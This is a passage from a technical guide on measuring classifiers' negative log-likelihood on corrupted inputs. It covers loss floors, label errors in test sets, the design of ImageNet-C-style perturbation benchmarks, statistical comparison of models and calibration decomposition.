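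The first bracket cannot be negative if the noise is related to the label only through the clean input. A forecaster with the clean inputs could add the noise and then predict exactly as the best forecaster on noisy inputs would, for an expected NLL of H(Y | X̃). The best forecast from the clean inputs must score at least as well, so H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X̃). This is the data-processing inequality, and it also holds for continuous outcomes, with densities in place of probabilities.

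The proviso matters in practice. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with an old bedside machine, the grain in the image is a clue to the diagnosis, and the noisy images may be easier to classify than clean images of the same patients.

The inequality gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) states a general version, in which the best achievable loss on corrupted data is never below that on clean data, and points out that this does not rank different corruptions by the harm they do. Some corruptions, such as inverting the colours of a photograph, do no harm in this sense because they can be reversed and so lose no information. A network not trained on inverted photographs may still do very badly on them, but the whole rise in its score would be divergence.

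Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, make the same point with encryption. An encrypted film review contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original, but an ordinary language model cannot use it. They measure "usable" information, which is what the best model of a given family can extract, and note that processing an input can increase it. They call this a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. That seems the better description, because the inequality concerns the best of all possible predictors. A slight blur might improve a classifier's NLL, perhaps by smoothing away grain that interfered with its predictions, but it would not lower the floor.

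### Noise that the model could notice

Suppose the faulty sensor fails in 40% of cases, and when it fails it reports 0 or 1 at random. Half of the random readings match what a working sensor would have shown, so the flip rate is still 20%. If a warning light comes on at every failure, the best forecast is 0.95 when the light is off and 0.5 when it is on. Accuracy is still 0.77, but the floor drops from 0.539 to 0.396.

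A model that always predicts 0.77, regardless of the light, is perfectly calibrated because it is right 77% of the time, but it scores 0.539. This is 0.143 nats above the floor of 0.396. The difference is its grouping loss, which comes from giving the same prediction to distinguishable cases. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reviews how NLL divides into calibration error and refinement error, and how refinement error divides into the floor and the grouping loss. For the original model, which predicts 0.95 regardless of the light, calibration error is 0.189, grouping loss is 0.143 and the floor is 0.396. Rescaling its confidence with a temperature could remove the calibration error but not the grouping loss.

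A network can in principle estimate from a photograph how grainy it is and lower its confidence accordingly, but a mistyped age in a table usually shows no sign of being wrong.

### Estimating the floor

On real data, H(Y | X̃) is unknown, so a test gives only the sum of the floor and the divergence. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to having only one recorded label per input. If a noisy reading of 1 came with the label 1, that single case does not show whether 0.77 or 0.95 was the right probability to state. In the sensor example, one could count how often the label matches the reading over many identical readings, but this is not possible with photographs because no two are identical.

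**Simulated data.** Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing the data. In one of their tasks, a program draws the circumstances of an imaginary company, decides by a fixed rule plus a hidden random adjustment whether it defaults on its debts, and writes a memo about it for a model to read. They know the probability of every combination of circumstances, so they can add up those that would produce the same memo and calculate the exact chance of default. They then remove facts from the memo. For defaults these are the company's cash buffer and then also its upcoming repayments. In a similar task about whether a journal accepts a paper, they are the paper's novelty and then also its technical validity. Converted from bits to nats, the floors are:

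| Task | All facts shown | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company default | 0.091 | 0.211 | 0.373 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.114 | 0.194 | 0.250 |

Hiding the cash buffer more than doubles the lowest possible NLL. About 21% of the companies default, and always predicting that rate scores 0.515. Hiding both facts removes about two thirds of a perfect forecaster's advantage over that constant prediction.

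Because the floor is known, the excess above it can be calculated as the model's divergence from the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model built to return probabilities, on the paper task with novelty hidden. With no worked examples in the prompt, the divergence was 0.199 nats for Luna and 0.248 for Jev. With 50 examples, Luna's rose to 0.411 and Jev's fell to 0.203. Adding the floor of 0.194 gives Luna an expected NLL of about 0.605 with 50 examples, which is worse than the 0.552 from always stating the overall acceptance rate. Jev's expected NLL with 50 examples is about 0.397, about half of which was avoidable.

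Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with images in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that assigns an exact density to every image, on each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals). They generated new images from the flows and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each class. The floor was 0.012 nats. A ResNet-18 classifier trained on 100 of these images scored 0.160 nats above the floor. One trained on 40,000 scored 0.026 above it, so about two thirds of its loss was still avoidable.

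When Khorasani and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the images, accuracy fell from over 97% to about 77%. The drop alone doesn't show how much was due to lost information and how much to model failure. The exact floor is also much harder to calculate for a noisy image than for a clean one, because it requires averaging the flow's density over every clean image that the noise could have turned into the noisy one. Even then, the floor applies only to the simulated images, and real photographs of cats and dogs may be more or less ambiguous than those the flows generate.

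No model can beat the floor on average, so any model's NLL on noisy inputs is an upper bound on the floor, up to sampling error. Models trained on the same kind of noise usually give the tightest bounds. With enough noisy readings, such a model would learn to predict 0.77 and score 0.539. That is 0.189 lower than the original model's score, which is the original model's full excess over the floor. On harder tasks the retrained model will also score above the floor, so the gap between the two models understates the avoidable loss.

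Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this method to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned the language model BERT-base separately on the original pairs, on pairs with the words in random order, and on the second sentence alone. Averaged over the three classes, shuffling the words raised the refitted model's log loss by only 0.05 nats, while removing the first sentence raised it by 0.43. If shuffling raises the loss of a model trained on normal sentences by much more than 0.05 nats, most of the increase is probably because the model hasn't adapted to shuffled text. Each of these figures is a difference between two upper bounds, so it estimates the rise in the floor but doesn't bound it. Training for too long also makes the estimate less accurate. After ten passes through the data,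 the models' held-out log loss had worsened markedly, although their accuracy had barely fallen.

A retrained model can be well above the floor. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) used photographs in 16 classes with phase noise, which distorts the alignment of the patterns that make up an image. A VGG-19 network fine-tuned on the noise misclassified 11.1% of the images, and a single human judge misclassified 9.99%. Combining the network's probabilities with the person's label reduced the error to 6.62%. The person saw only the same noisy pictures, so the pictures must have contained information that the network missed.

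The same technique gives an upper bound, in nats, on the floor for the clean images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kerrigan and colleagues recalibrated four networks, which then had NLLs of 0.14 to 0.35. Adding one human label per image lowered the NLLs to between 0.08 and 0.14, so the floor was at most about 0.08.

**Repeated human labels.** If several people label the same degraded image, their disagreement gives some idea of how ambiguous it is. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reports such labels for 4,800 images at four levels of noise, with six people judging each image. Six labels understate the ambiguity on average, because small samples often look more unanimous than they should. If the true split is 77 to 23, the entropy calculated from six labels averages 0.44 nats instead of 0.54.

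A larger difficulty is that people's disagreement need not match the uncertainty in the image. Steyvers and colleagues used some images that at most one of the six people identified but at least four out of five networks got right. Those images were hard for people but still contained the information needed to identify them. People can also agree on a wrong answer, which would make the floor look too low.

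*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) proposes the distribution of human labels as a better estimate of the true probabilities than a single label, and supplies such distributions for the CIFAR-10 test images. With this estimate, expected NLL is the cross-entropy between the human distribution and the model's. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight vision models with human disagreement on these images and on a set of facial expressions, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55. Either the models or the human distributions could explain the low correlations. For facial expressions, where the right answer is arguably whatever people perceive, human disagreement is a reasonable estimate of the floor on expected NLL. In a corruption test, the clean photograph determines the right answer, so disagreement over the noisy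 version is only a rough guide to the floor.

Of the three methods, retraining on the noise is usually the most practical, because it needs no new labels and gives a bound in the same units as the score. Statistical shortcuts are less dependable. Dai and colleagues tried two standard nearest-neighbour estimators of the lowest possible error rate on their simulated data, and the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases.

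### Wrong labels in the test set

Label noise raises the floor too. Suppose class k has true probability qₖ, and with probability ε an annotator replaces the correct label with one of the other K − 1 classes at random. The recorded label is then k with probability

q̃ₖ = (1 − ε) qₖ + ε (1 − qₖ)/(K − 1).

The best prediction is therefore q̃, and the floor is its entropy, H(q̃). As long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, the formula moves every probability part of the way towards 1/K. This flattens the distribution and raises its entropy. If the true class is never in doubt, the floor is

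−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln(ε/(K − 1)).

With one label in ten wrong, the floor on the loss rises from 0.325 nats for two classes to 0.545 for ten and 1.016 for a thousand. *Label Noise* (2023) proves a general bound of this kind and suggests checking the loss against it during training, because a loss below the bound is a sign that the model has begun to memorise wrong labels.

Wrong labels can also hide part of the effect of noisy inputs. If annotators flip 10% of the labels in the sensor example, the floor rises from 0.199 to 0.405 on clean readings but only from 0.539 to 0.597 on noisy ones. The information lost to the faulty sensor then appears to be 0.192 nats instead of 0.341. For the model that always states 0.95, the measured rise shrinks from 0.530 to 0.424. The same happens with the simulated companies. When all facts are shown, going from no hidden random adjustment to one at twice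 the usual frequency raises the lowest possible error rate from zero to 5.2%. When two facts are hidden, the same change raises it only from 15.8% to 17.6%.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet and 5.85% for CIFAR-100. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers then judged each flagged case, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

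Only some of these are simple mistakes. Of ImageNet's 2,916 failed labels, the workers agreed on a single replacement for 1,428. Most of the other images showed several of the classes at once or left the workers divided. Annotators also tend to confuse similar classes, such as labelling a tiger as a cheetah, so the formula for random flips overstates the floor when there are many classes. At ImageNet's error rate, the formula gives a floor of 0.62 nats, but the floor would be 0.22 nats if annotators confused each class with only one other.

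Even CIFAR-10's 54 wrong labels out of 10,000 could decide which of two models scores better. Suppose one model always gives 0.9999 to the class that is really correct and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. If all 54 labels are treated as plain mistakes, the model's loss on each is 11.4 nats, and its NLL is 0.062, almost all of it from those 54 images. A more cautious model that gives 0.99 to the correct class has a lower NLL, 0.047, although it is worse on each of the 9,946 correctly labelled images. If every label were correct, the first model would score 0.0001 and the second 0.010. The 0.06 that the wrong labels add to the first model's NLL is large compared with the recalibrated networks' NLLs of 0.14 to 0.35 on the same dataset.

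A tester who knows the flip rate can apply the formula for q̃ to the model's probabilities before scoring them. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped, a model that gives 0.999 to the correct class then scores 0.325 instead of 0.692, and the true probabilities again give the best expected score. The correction needs a good estimate of which classes annotators confuse, so it is safer to have people recheck the labels if the test set is small enough. They should use the clean images and check the same cases for every model, since removing only the labels to which one model gives low probability would favour that model.

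Accuracy is less sensitive to label errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the bad labels left the accuracy rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unchanged. But they also found that larger models reproduced the systematic labelling errors more often than smaller ones. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet were six percentage points higher, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

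## Building the perturbed test and comparing models on it

A tester builds a perturbed test by degrading clean, labelled inputs in a known way, then runs every model on the degraded inputs. Choices such as the type of blur and the order of averaging can determine which model gets the better NLL.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most tests on degraded images follow the design from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four categories, plus one extra type per category for tuning.

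| Category | Test types | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Each type comes in five severities. Applying all 75 combinations to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet gives 3.75 million test images, known as ImageNet-C. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich made the corruption vary from image to image, so each photograph gets different fog, for example. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10.

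Hendrycks and Dietterich scored networks by their error rates. They also tested how often small changes to an input flip a prediction, and decided against using predicted probabilities in that test because networks differ in calibration. A tester who uses NLL wants the score to reflect those differences.

### Choosing perturbations

The test should use perturbations that the model is expected to meet in use. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by where they arise: in the environment, in the sensor and optics, in the camera's processing and compression, or in later transfer. Faults that look alike, such as different kinds of blur, can have different causes. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and a camera's smoothing software often softens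 the whole picture evenly. A model that copes with one of these blurs may fail on another.

In tables, the likely faults are missing entries, measurement error, wrong units and scrambled columns. Shuffling a column's values across rows keeps their distribution but breaks their link to the label. In text, the likely faults include dropped letters, typos from hitting a neighbouring key and speech-recognition mistakes.

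ImageNet-C's mix of corruptions does not represent any particular application. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that it has three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) used only four of its corruption types and added six of their own to imitate sensor and transmission faults, such as dead pixels and lost scan lines.

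The tester must also decide between an average case and a worst case. Writing c for a random corruption and δ for a change no larger than some budget b, the two scores are

average case: E_c E_(x,y) [−ln p(y | c(x))],
worst case: E_(x,y) [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of −ln p(y | x + δ)].

For the worst case, the tester searches for the most harmful δ for each model separately, so the models receive different inputs, and a weak search makes a model look better than it is. Good results on random noise do not imply good results under attack, but the two are somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks, which other researchers had already bypassed, still cut by 41% the rate at which ordinary small perturbations flipped a network's predictions. The rest of this procedure covers the average case, which is more useful when bad cameras and typing errors are more likely than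 an attack.

### Setting severities

Two corruptions at the same severity level, such as 3, can differ in strength. Becker and colleagues measured how much each ImageNet-C program changes a set of everyday photographs. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels each time the mean squared change per pixel grows tenfold.

| PSNR in decibels at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
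|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

The mildest fog changes the pixels far more than the harshest JPEG compression. Some severity scales are also out of order. Elastic transformation, for example, is strongest at severity 2. The five levels of glass blur appear out of order when measured by PSNR, but they are in the expected order when measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure visual difference.

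A larger change in the pixels does not always make an image harder to classify. At severity 5 in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, covering a patch of the photograph gave a PSNR of 11.8 and Gaussian noise gave 13.4, so the patch was the larger change. But the three classifiers tested were right on 47% to 54% of the patched photographs and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones. Severity numbers can therefore be used to follow one corruption as it gets stronger, but they are nearly useless for judging whether a model is more robust to fog than to blur.

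Testers who write their own corruptions should fix the severities before scoring any model, or they may choose levels that favour a particular model. Zhang and colleagues did this using 500 images per dataset. They required each corruption to get steadily stronger, with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falling from about 25 at severity 1 to between 12 and 14 at severity 5. For tabular data, severity could be the share of missing cells or the noise as a fraction of each column's standard deviation. For text, it could be the share of altered characters.

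The top severity can be very harsh, because NLL still separates models whose accuracy has fallen to chance. With 16 equally common classes and unrecognisable images, the best possible average score is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and any excess over that comes from unwarranted confidence.

### Checking that the labels still hold

A perturbation is a fair test if it only hides the right answer, but it adds label noise if it changes the answer. If the tester crops a fox out of a picture that also shows a dog, the label "fox" is wrong and the tester should drop the case. Becker and colleagues give an example from object detection, where elastic transformation moves the objects but not the marked boxes. Part of the resulting loss then comes from the misplaced boxes.

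In a comparison by NLL, dropping the highest severity because it hides most of the objects would discard the cases that show which models make less confident predictions when objects are hidden.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) checked their test more thoroughly than most. They removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class, and had 19 people classify distorted images in a laboratory. They also fine-tuned a large network on the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs with stickers pasted over them and from 51.2% to 93.6% on photographs cut into bent vertical lines. The distorted images therefore still contained much of the information that the network had failed to use before fine-tuning. In a smaller project, two people could label a sample of perturbed inputs without seeing the originals, and the tester could inspect the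 cases where they disagree with the recorded label.

The relation between input and label may change even when every label is right. Li and colleagues describe their test as a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, use the same term for CIFAR-10-C but add that they did not test whether these probabilities stay the same. The faulty sensor described earlier is not a covariate shift, because the fault changed how often a reading matched the label.

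### Pairing, nesting and random seeds

The tester should record which clean original each perturbed input came from. Zhang and colleagues ran each photograph through each model twice, once clean and once corrupted. Some photographs are much harder than others, and pairing the two versions lets the tester subtract that difficulty rather than rely on it averaging out.

Each stronger version of the test should contain the edits made in the weaker ones. To simulate dead pixels, the tester can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At each severity, the tester then blackens the pixels whose number is below the chosen rate, so every pixel blackened at a rate of 1% is also blackened at 22%. The same method works for empty table cells and mistyped letters. For Gaussian noise, the tester draws one noise pattern per image and multiplies it by a larger number at each higher severity.

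Without nesting, the single typo at severity 1 might hit the word that decides whether a film review is favourable, while the three typos at severity 2 hit only "the" and "of". The review would then be easier to classify at severity 2 than at severity 1. These accidents tend to average out over a large test set, but they add noise to every comparison between severities.

All models must receive identical perturbed inputs. The usual way to ensure this is to fix the random seed, but this is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues derived each image's mask from Python's hash function, which by default gives different values each time Python starts. They had to fix a separate setting, PYTHONHASHSEED, or the masks would have changed between runs while every other random number stayed the same.

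Saving the perturbed inputs once in a lossless format avoids the problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A tester who does the same should compress the clean originals the same way.

If the test set is small, testing several random perturbations of each input gives a steadier estimate. The tester should average the NLLs from these draws, not the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities first would score an ensemble over the draws instead of the model as it will be used, and because −ln is convex, the resulting loss is never higher than the average NLL.

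### Applying the corruption at the right stage

Corruption should be added where it would arise in use, which is normally before any preprocessing. Image classifiers usually rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1, subtract the training set's mean and divide by its standard deviation. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the raw corrupted arrays of CIFAR-10-C and then applied the same constants as in training. The standard deviation of the red channel was 0.247, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes noise of 0.405 after normalisation. Adding noise of 0.1 after normalisation instead would make it only about a quarter as strong as intended.

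Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on the corrupted images is also a mistake in an ordinary test. It would undo much of a change in brightness or contrast, so it effectively adapts the model to the test data. Some methods do this on purpose, and their results belong in a separate comparison.

It matters whether inputs are perturbed before or after preprocessing. Blur a few pixels wide on a large photograph nearly vanishes when the software shrinks the picture to the model's input size. Table entries should be removed before the program that fills in missing values runs, because that program is part of the system under test. Typing errors should be added before the text is split into tokens, since a misspelt word often splits into quite different tokens from the correct spelling.

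### Keeping the test corruptions out of training and tuning

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they do. They allow training on other distortions, and the four extra corruption types are for tuning. The rule covers calibration data as well. A temperature fitted on foggy photographs gives a model an advantage on foggy test photographs that it would not have in unfamiliar bad weather.

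Departing from the rule does no harm if readers know about it. *BIRD* (2025), a study of how to transfer robustness from one network to another, trained the teacher networks on the 15 main types and tested the students on the four spare ones. This clearly separates the training types from the test types, although speckle noise is similar to the Gaussian noise that the teachers had seen.

For models trained on images from the web, it may no longer be possible to keep the test's perturbations out of the training data. Li and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a large web collection used for training. They argue that good scores on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model was trained on such pictures. Their own test uses distortions so artificial that they should be rare online, such as photographs rebuilt as mosaics of other photographs.

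Overlap between the training and test perturbations matters more for some purposes than others. If a model will be used on grainy security footage, training on grainy images is an advantage, and its score on mosaics of tiny pictures is a poor guide to how well it will do. But a test that shares its perturbations with the training data can't show that the model will handle kinds of damage absent from its training.

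### From a table of scores to one number

The analysis starts with the NLL for clean inputs and for each type and severity. With ImageNet-C that makes 76 values per model. Any single figure is a weighted average of them,

score = Σ_c Σ_s w(c, s) · NLL(c, s),

and the weights are a claim about what the model will meet. Ideally, they are the frequencies expected in use, with clean inputs included.

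The usual choice of equal weights for all types favours the categories that have more of them. Suppose models D and E have these average NLLs:

| | Noise (3 types) | Blur (4) | Weather (4) | Digital (4) | Mean over types | Mean over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.813 | 1.775 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.800 | 1.800 |

E is better if every type counts equally, and D is better if every category does. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with those already there, so that robustness to one does not largely imply robustness to another. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) provides some evidence for balancing categories. It compares thousands of benchmarks made from different combinations of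 corruptions, and those that covered the categories evenly agreed better with tests on naturally difficult images. Weighting categories equally is therefore a sensible default when it is unknown how often each corruption occurs in use.

The choice of severities can also reverse a ranking. In Mahfoozi and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, a plain network had an average NLL of 1.285 over the five severities, against 1.283 for SNGP, a network with a different output layer. At severity 5 alone, the plain network did better, with 1.718 against 1.747. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so neither ranking is secure. Scores reported "on CIFAR-10-C" can come from different tests. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, tests only at severity 5, while Mahfoozi and colleagues average over 19 corruption types, including the spare ones.

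Ranking models by their NLL on corrupted inputs often gives a different order from ranking them by how much their NLL rises from clean inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich report both measures for error rates, scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7 for its errors on corrupted images but 105.0 for the increase over its clean errors. It was more accurate than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but its error rate rose more.

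Ranking models by their NLL on perturbed inputs can also give a different order from ranking them by how much their NLL rises from clean inputs. Of the five models Mahfoozi and colleagues tested, SGPA had the worst NLL at severity 5, 1.770, but the smallest rise, 0.822. The model with the best NLL, 1.613, had a rise of 0.900. The choice of model should depend on the NLL on perturbed inputs, because that reflects the performance the user will experience. The rise is a diagnostic and not a proper score, since a model can reduce it by doing worse on clean inputs.

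**Means, medians and quartiles.** A mean over corruption types can hide very bad scores on a few of them, and a user would want to know which ones. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) gives the mean, median and quartiles of NLL over 16 corruption types at the highest severity. On ImageNet, a network that averaged predictions made with random parts switched off (dropout) had a slightly better median than the plain network, 5.093 against 5.115. Its mean was clearly worse, 5.553 against 5.234, and so were both its quartiles. The dropout network's mean is so far above its median because it did very badly on a few corruptions.

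Medians over types are a useful supplement, but medians over individual cases are misleading. In the earlier example, the overconfident model gets 5% of cases wrong but still has a much lower median loss than the honest one, because the median doesn't reflect the losses on those cases.

### How certain is the difference?

Suppose models A and B see the same n perturbed inputs. For input i, the paired difference is

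dᵢ = ln p_B(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ) − ln p_A(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ),

which is positive when A has the higher loss. The estimate is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation. To compare rises, the tester subtracts each input's clean difference from its perturbed one and proceeds in the same way.

Pairing the losses by input gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two models, because models tend to have high losses on the same inputs. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and the two sets of losses have a correlation of 0.9. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.021 if the two scores are treated as unrelated and 0.0067 if they are paired. A gap of 0.02 nats is then less than one standard error without pairing and about three with it.

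A small pilot can show how large the test must be. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level requires about 7.8 s²/Δ² inputs. In the example s is 0.67, so detecting a difference of 0.02 nats takes about 8,800 inputs. Li and colleagues planned their test similarly, using 4,368 photographs in 30 versions each so that a three-point difference in accuracy would be statistically significant.

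Results on corrupted copies of the same photograph can be correlated. If a test has 75 copies of each photograph and the paired differences for any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, treating all copies as independent makes the standard error 4.8 times too small. The simplest remedy is to average the differences over the copies of each photograph and then compute the standard error over photographs.

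The bootstrap handles more complicated cases. The tester draws photographs at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original, keeps all the copies of each photograph drawn along with both models' scores, and recomputes the mean difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for that difference. The unit to draw is the largest one that cases share, such as the patient for X-rays or the document for sentences. Nakai and colleagues similarly note that frames from one sequence are not independent in CIFAR-10-P, a companion to CIFAR-10-C made of ordered sequences of slightly changed images.

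These intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of photographs. They don't account for corruptions outside the test, because the 15 types are not a random sample of all possible image corruptions.

Testing two equally good models separately on all 75 combinations would produce nearly four "significant" differences on average at the 5% level. The tester can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as description. Otherwise, Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest of the 75 p-values with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

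**Training seeds.** A paired test on two trained networks shows which network is better, but not which training method is better, because retraining with a different random seed would give different networks. Mahfoozi and colleagues trained each model five times, averaged the NLL over corruption types within each run, and based their 95% intervals on the spread of the five averages. They used a multiplier of 1.96, but the t-distribution requires 2.78 for five runs, so the intervals should be about 40% wider. They also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. A comparison of training methods should include both sources of variation, which the tester can do by resampling runs and images together.

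Readers also need to know what "±" means. For four of their five models, Mahfoozi and colleagues report the same clean NLL and ± value in two tables, but they label the ± value a standard deviation in one table and a 95% interval in the other.

### One item in a thousand

Suppose models F and G give identical probabilities on 999 of 1,000 test items. On the last item, F gives the true answer a probability of 10⁻⁹ and G gives it 0.5. Their negative log-likelihoods on that item differ by ln(0.5/10⁻⁹), or 20.03 nats, so the mean difference over the test is 0.020 nats in G's favour.

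The standard error is also 0.020, because when a single item accounts for the whole difference D, the mean and the standard error both equal D/n. Their ratio is therefore always 1. If F had given the truth a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, the gap would have been ten times as large but no more statistically significant.

The bootstrap gives a similar result. About 37% of the resamples leave the item out and show no difference, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.060. The test provides little information about how often F fails like this. One failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If every failure adds 20 nats to F's total loss and G never has one, the true mean difference could be as small as 0.0005 or as large as 0.11. Ten such failures in 10,000 items would give the same mean difference of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.006, which would be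 fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

By the Bayes-factor argument for NLL, however, the single item multiplies the odds in favour of G by e^20.03, or about 500 million. Both calculations are correct. The Bayes factor compares the two models as exact statements of the probabilities, so it counts heavily against F that something it gave a one-in-a-billion chance happened. The standard error concerns how the two models would score on average over new items, and one surprising item is little evidence about that average.

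The tester should look at the item. If the label is wrong, F's confident prediction may have been correct, and the whole difference disappears. If the label is right, F's error would worry anyone who relies on its extreme probabilities, even though the difference in means is not significant. The report should give the comparison with and without the item and describe what went wrong.

### What a report must state

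- The clean dataset, the number of inputs, the number of independent sources behind them, and the NLL of always predicting the class frequencies.
- Each perturbation, with the program and version that produced it, its setting at every severity and a measure of its strength.
- How people checked the labels after perturbation, and how many cases the tester removed.
- The stage at which the perturbation enters, the file format, and the preprocessing that follows.
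- The random seeds, the number of draws per input, and whether stronger versions contain the weaker edits.
- Any training, tuning, calibration or adaptation data that contained the test corruptions, and what is known about the data behind pretrained models.
- The base of the logarithm, any probability floor or mixing, and how many cases reached the floor.
- The clean NLL and the NLL for every type and severity, with accuracy and the Brier score beside them.
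- The weights and the order of averaging behind any summary figure.
- The paired difference between models with its interval, the unit of resampling, the number of training seeds, and the meaning of every "±".
- The number of comparisons, and which of them the tester chose in advance.
- The cases with the largest losses, and whether the ranking survives without them.

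## Measuring how much of the loss recalibration removes

A model may have a high NLL on perturbed inputs because it is overconfident or because its probabilities separate the classes poorly. A tester can estimate each problem's contribution by recalibrating the probabilities after training and measuring how far the NLL falls.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Write f(X) for the list of probabilities that a model gives to a random input X. Write C for the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same list. The expected NLL then splits into two parts:

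expected NLL = E[KL(C ‖ f(X))] + E[H(C)].

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. The sensor model that keeps predicting 0.95 after noise cuts its accuracy to 0.77 has a calibration error of 0.189 nats and a refinement error of 0.539 nats.

The split itself is old, but Berta and colleagues give it a practical reading. Let g be a remapping, a rule that replaces each list of probabilities with another list. They prove that

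refinement error = min over g of NLL(g ∘ f),
calibration error = NLL(f) − min over g of NLL(g ∘ f).

Calibration error is the loss that the best remapping would remove, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. The best remapping replaces each list of predicted probabilities with the frequencies C. It depends only on the model's output, so it treats two photographs alike if the model gave them the same probabilities.

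A tester cannot search over all remappings on a finite test set, because almost every photograph gets its own list of probabilities. An unrestricted remapping could therefore give every true label a probability of 1 and reach an NLL of zero. Berta and colleagues instead search a small family of remappings. The fall in NLL estimates the calibration error, and the remaining NLL estimates the refinement error. With plenty of data, the calibration estimate tends to be too low and the refinement estimate too high, because a small family misses some possible improvements.

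Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and found that its calibration error and the loss remaining after recalibration reached their minimums at different times. Validation loss was lowest at a point where neither was at its minimum. The researchers suggest that once a network separates its training images well, it keeps lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. This would make it overconfident on new images even while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart.

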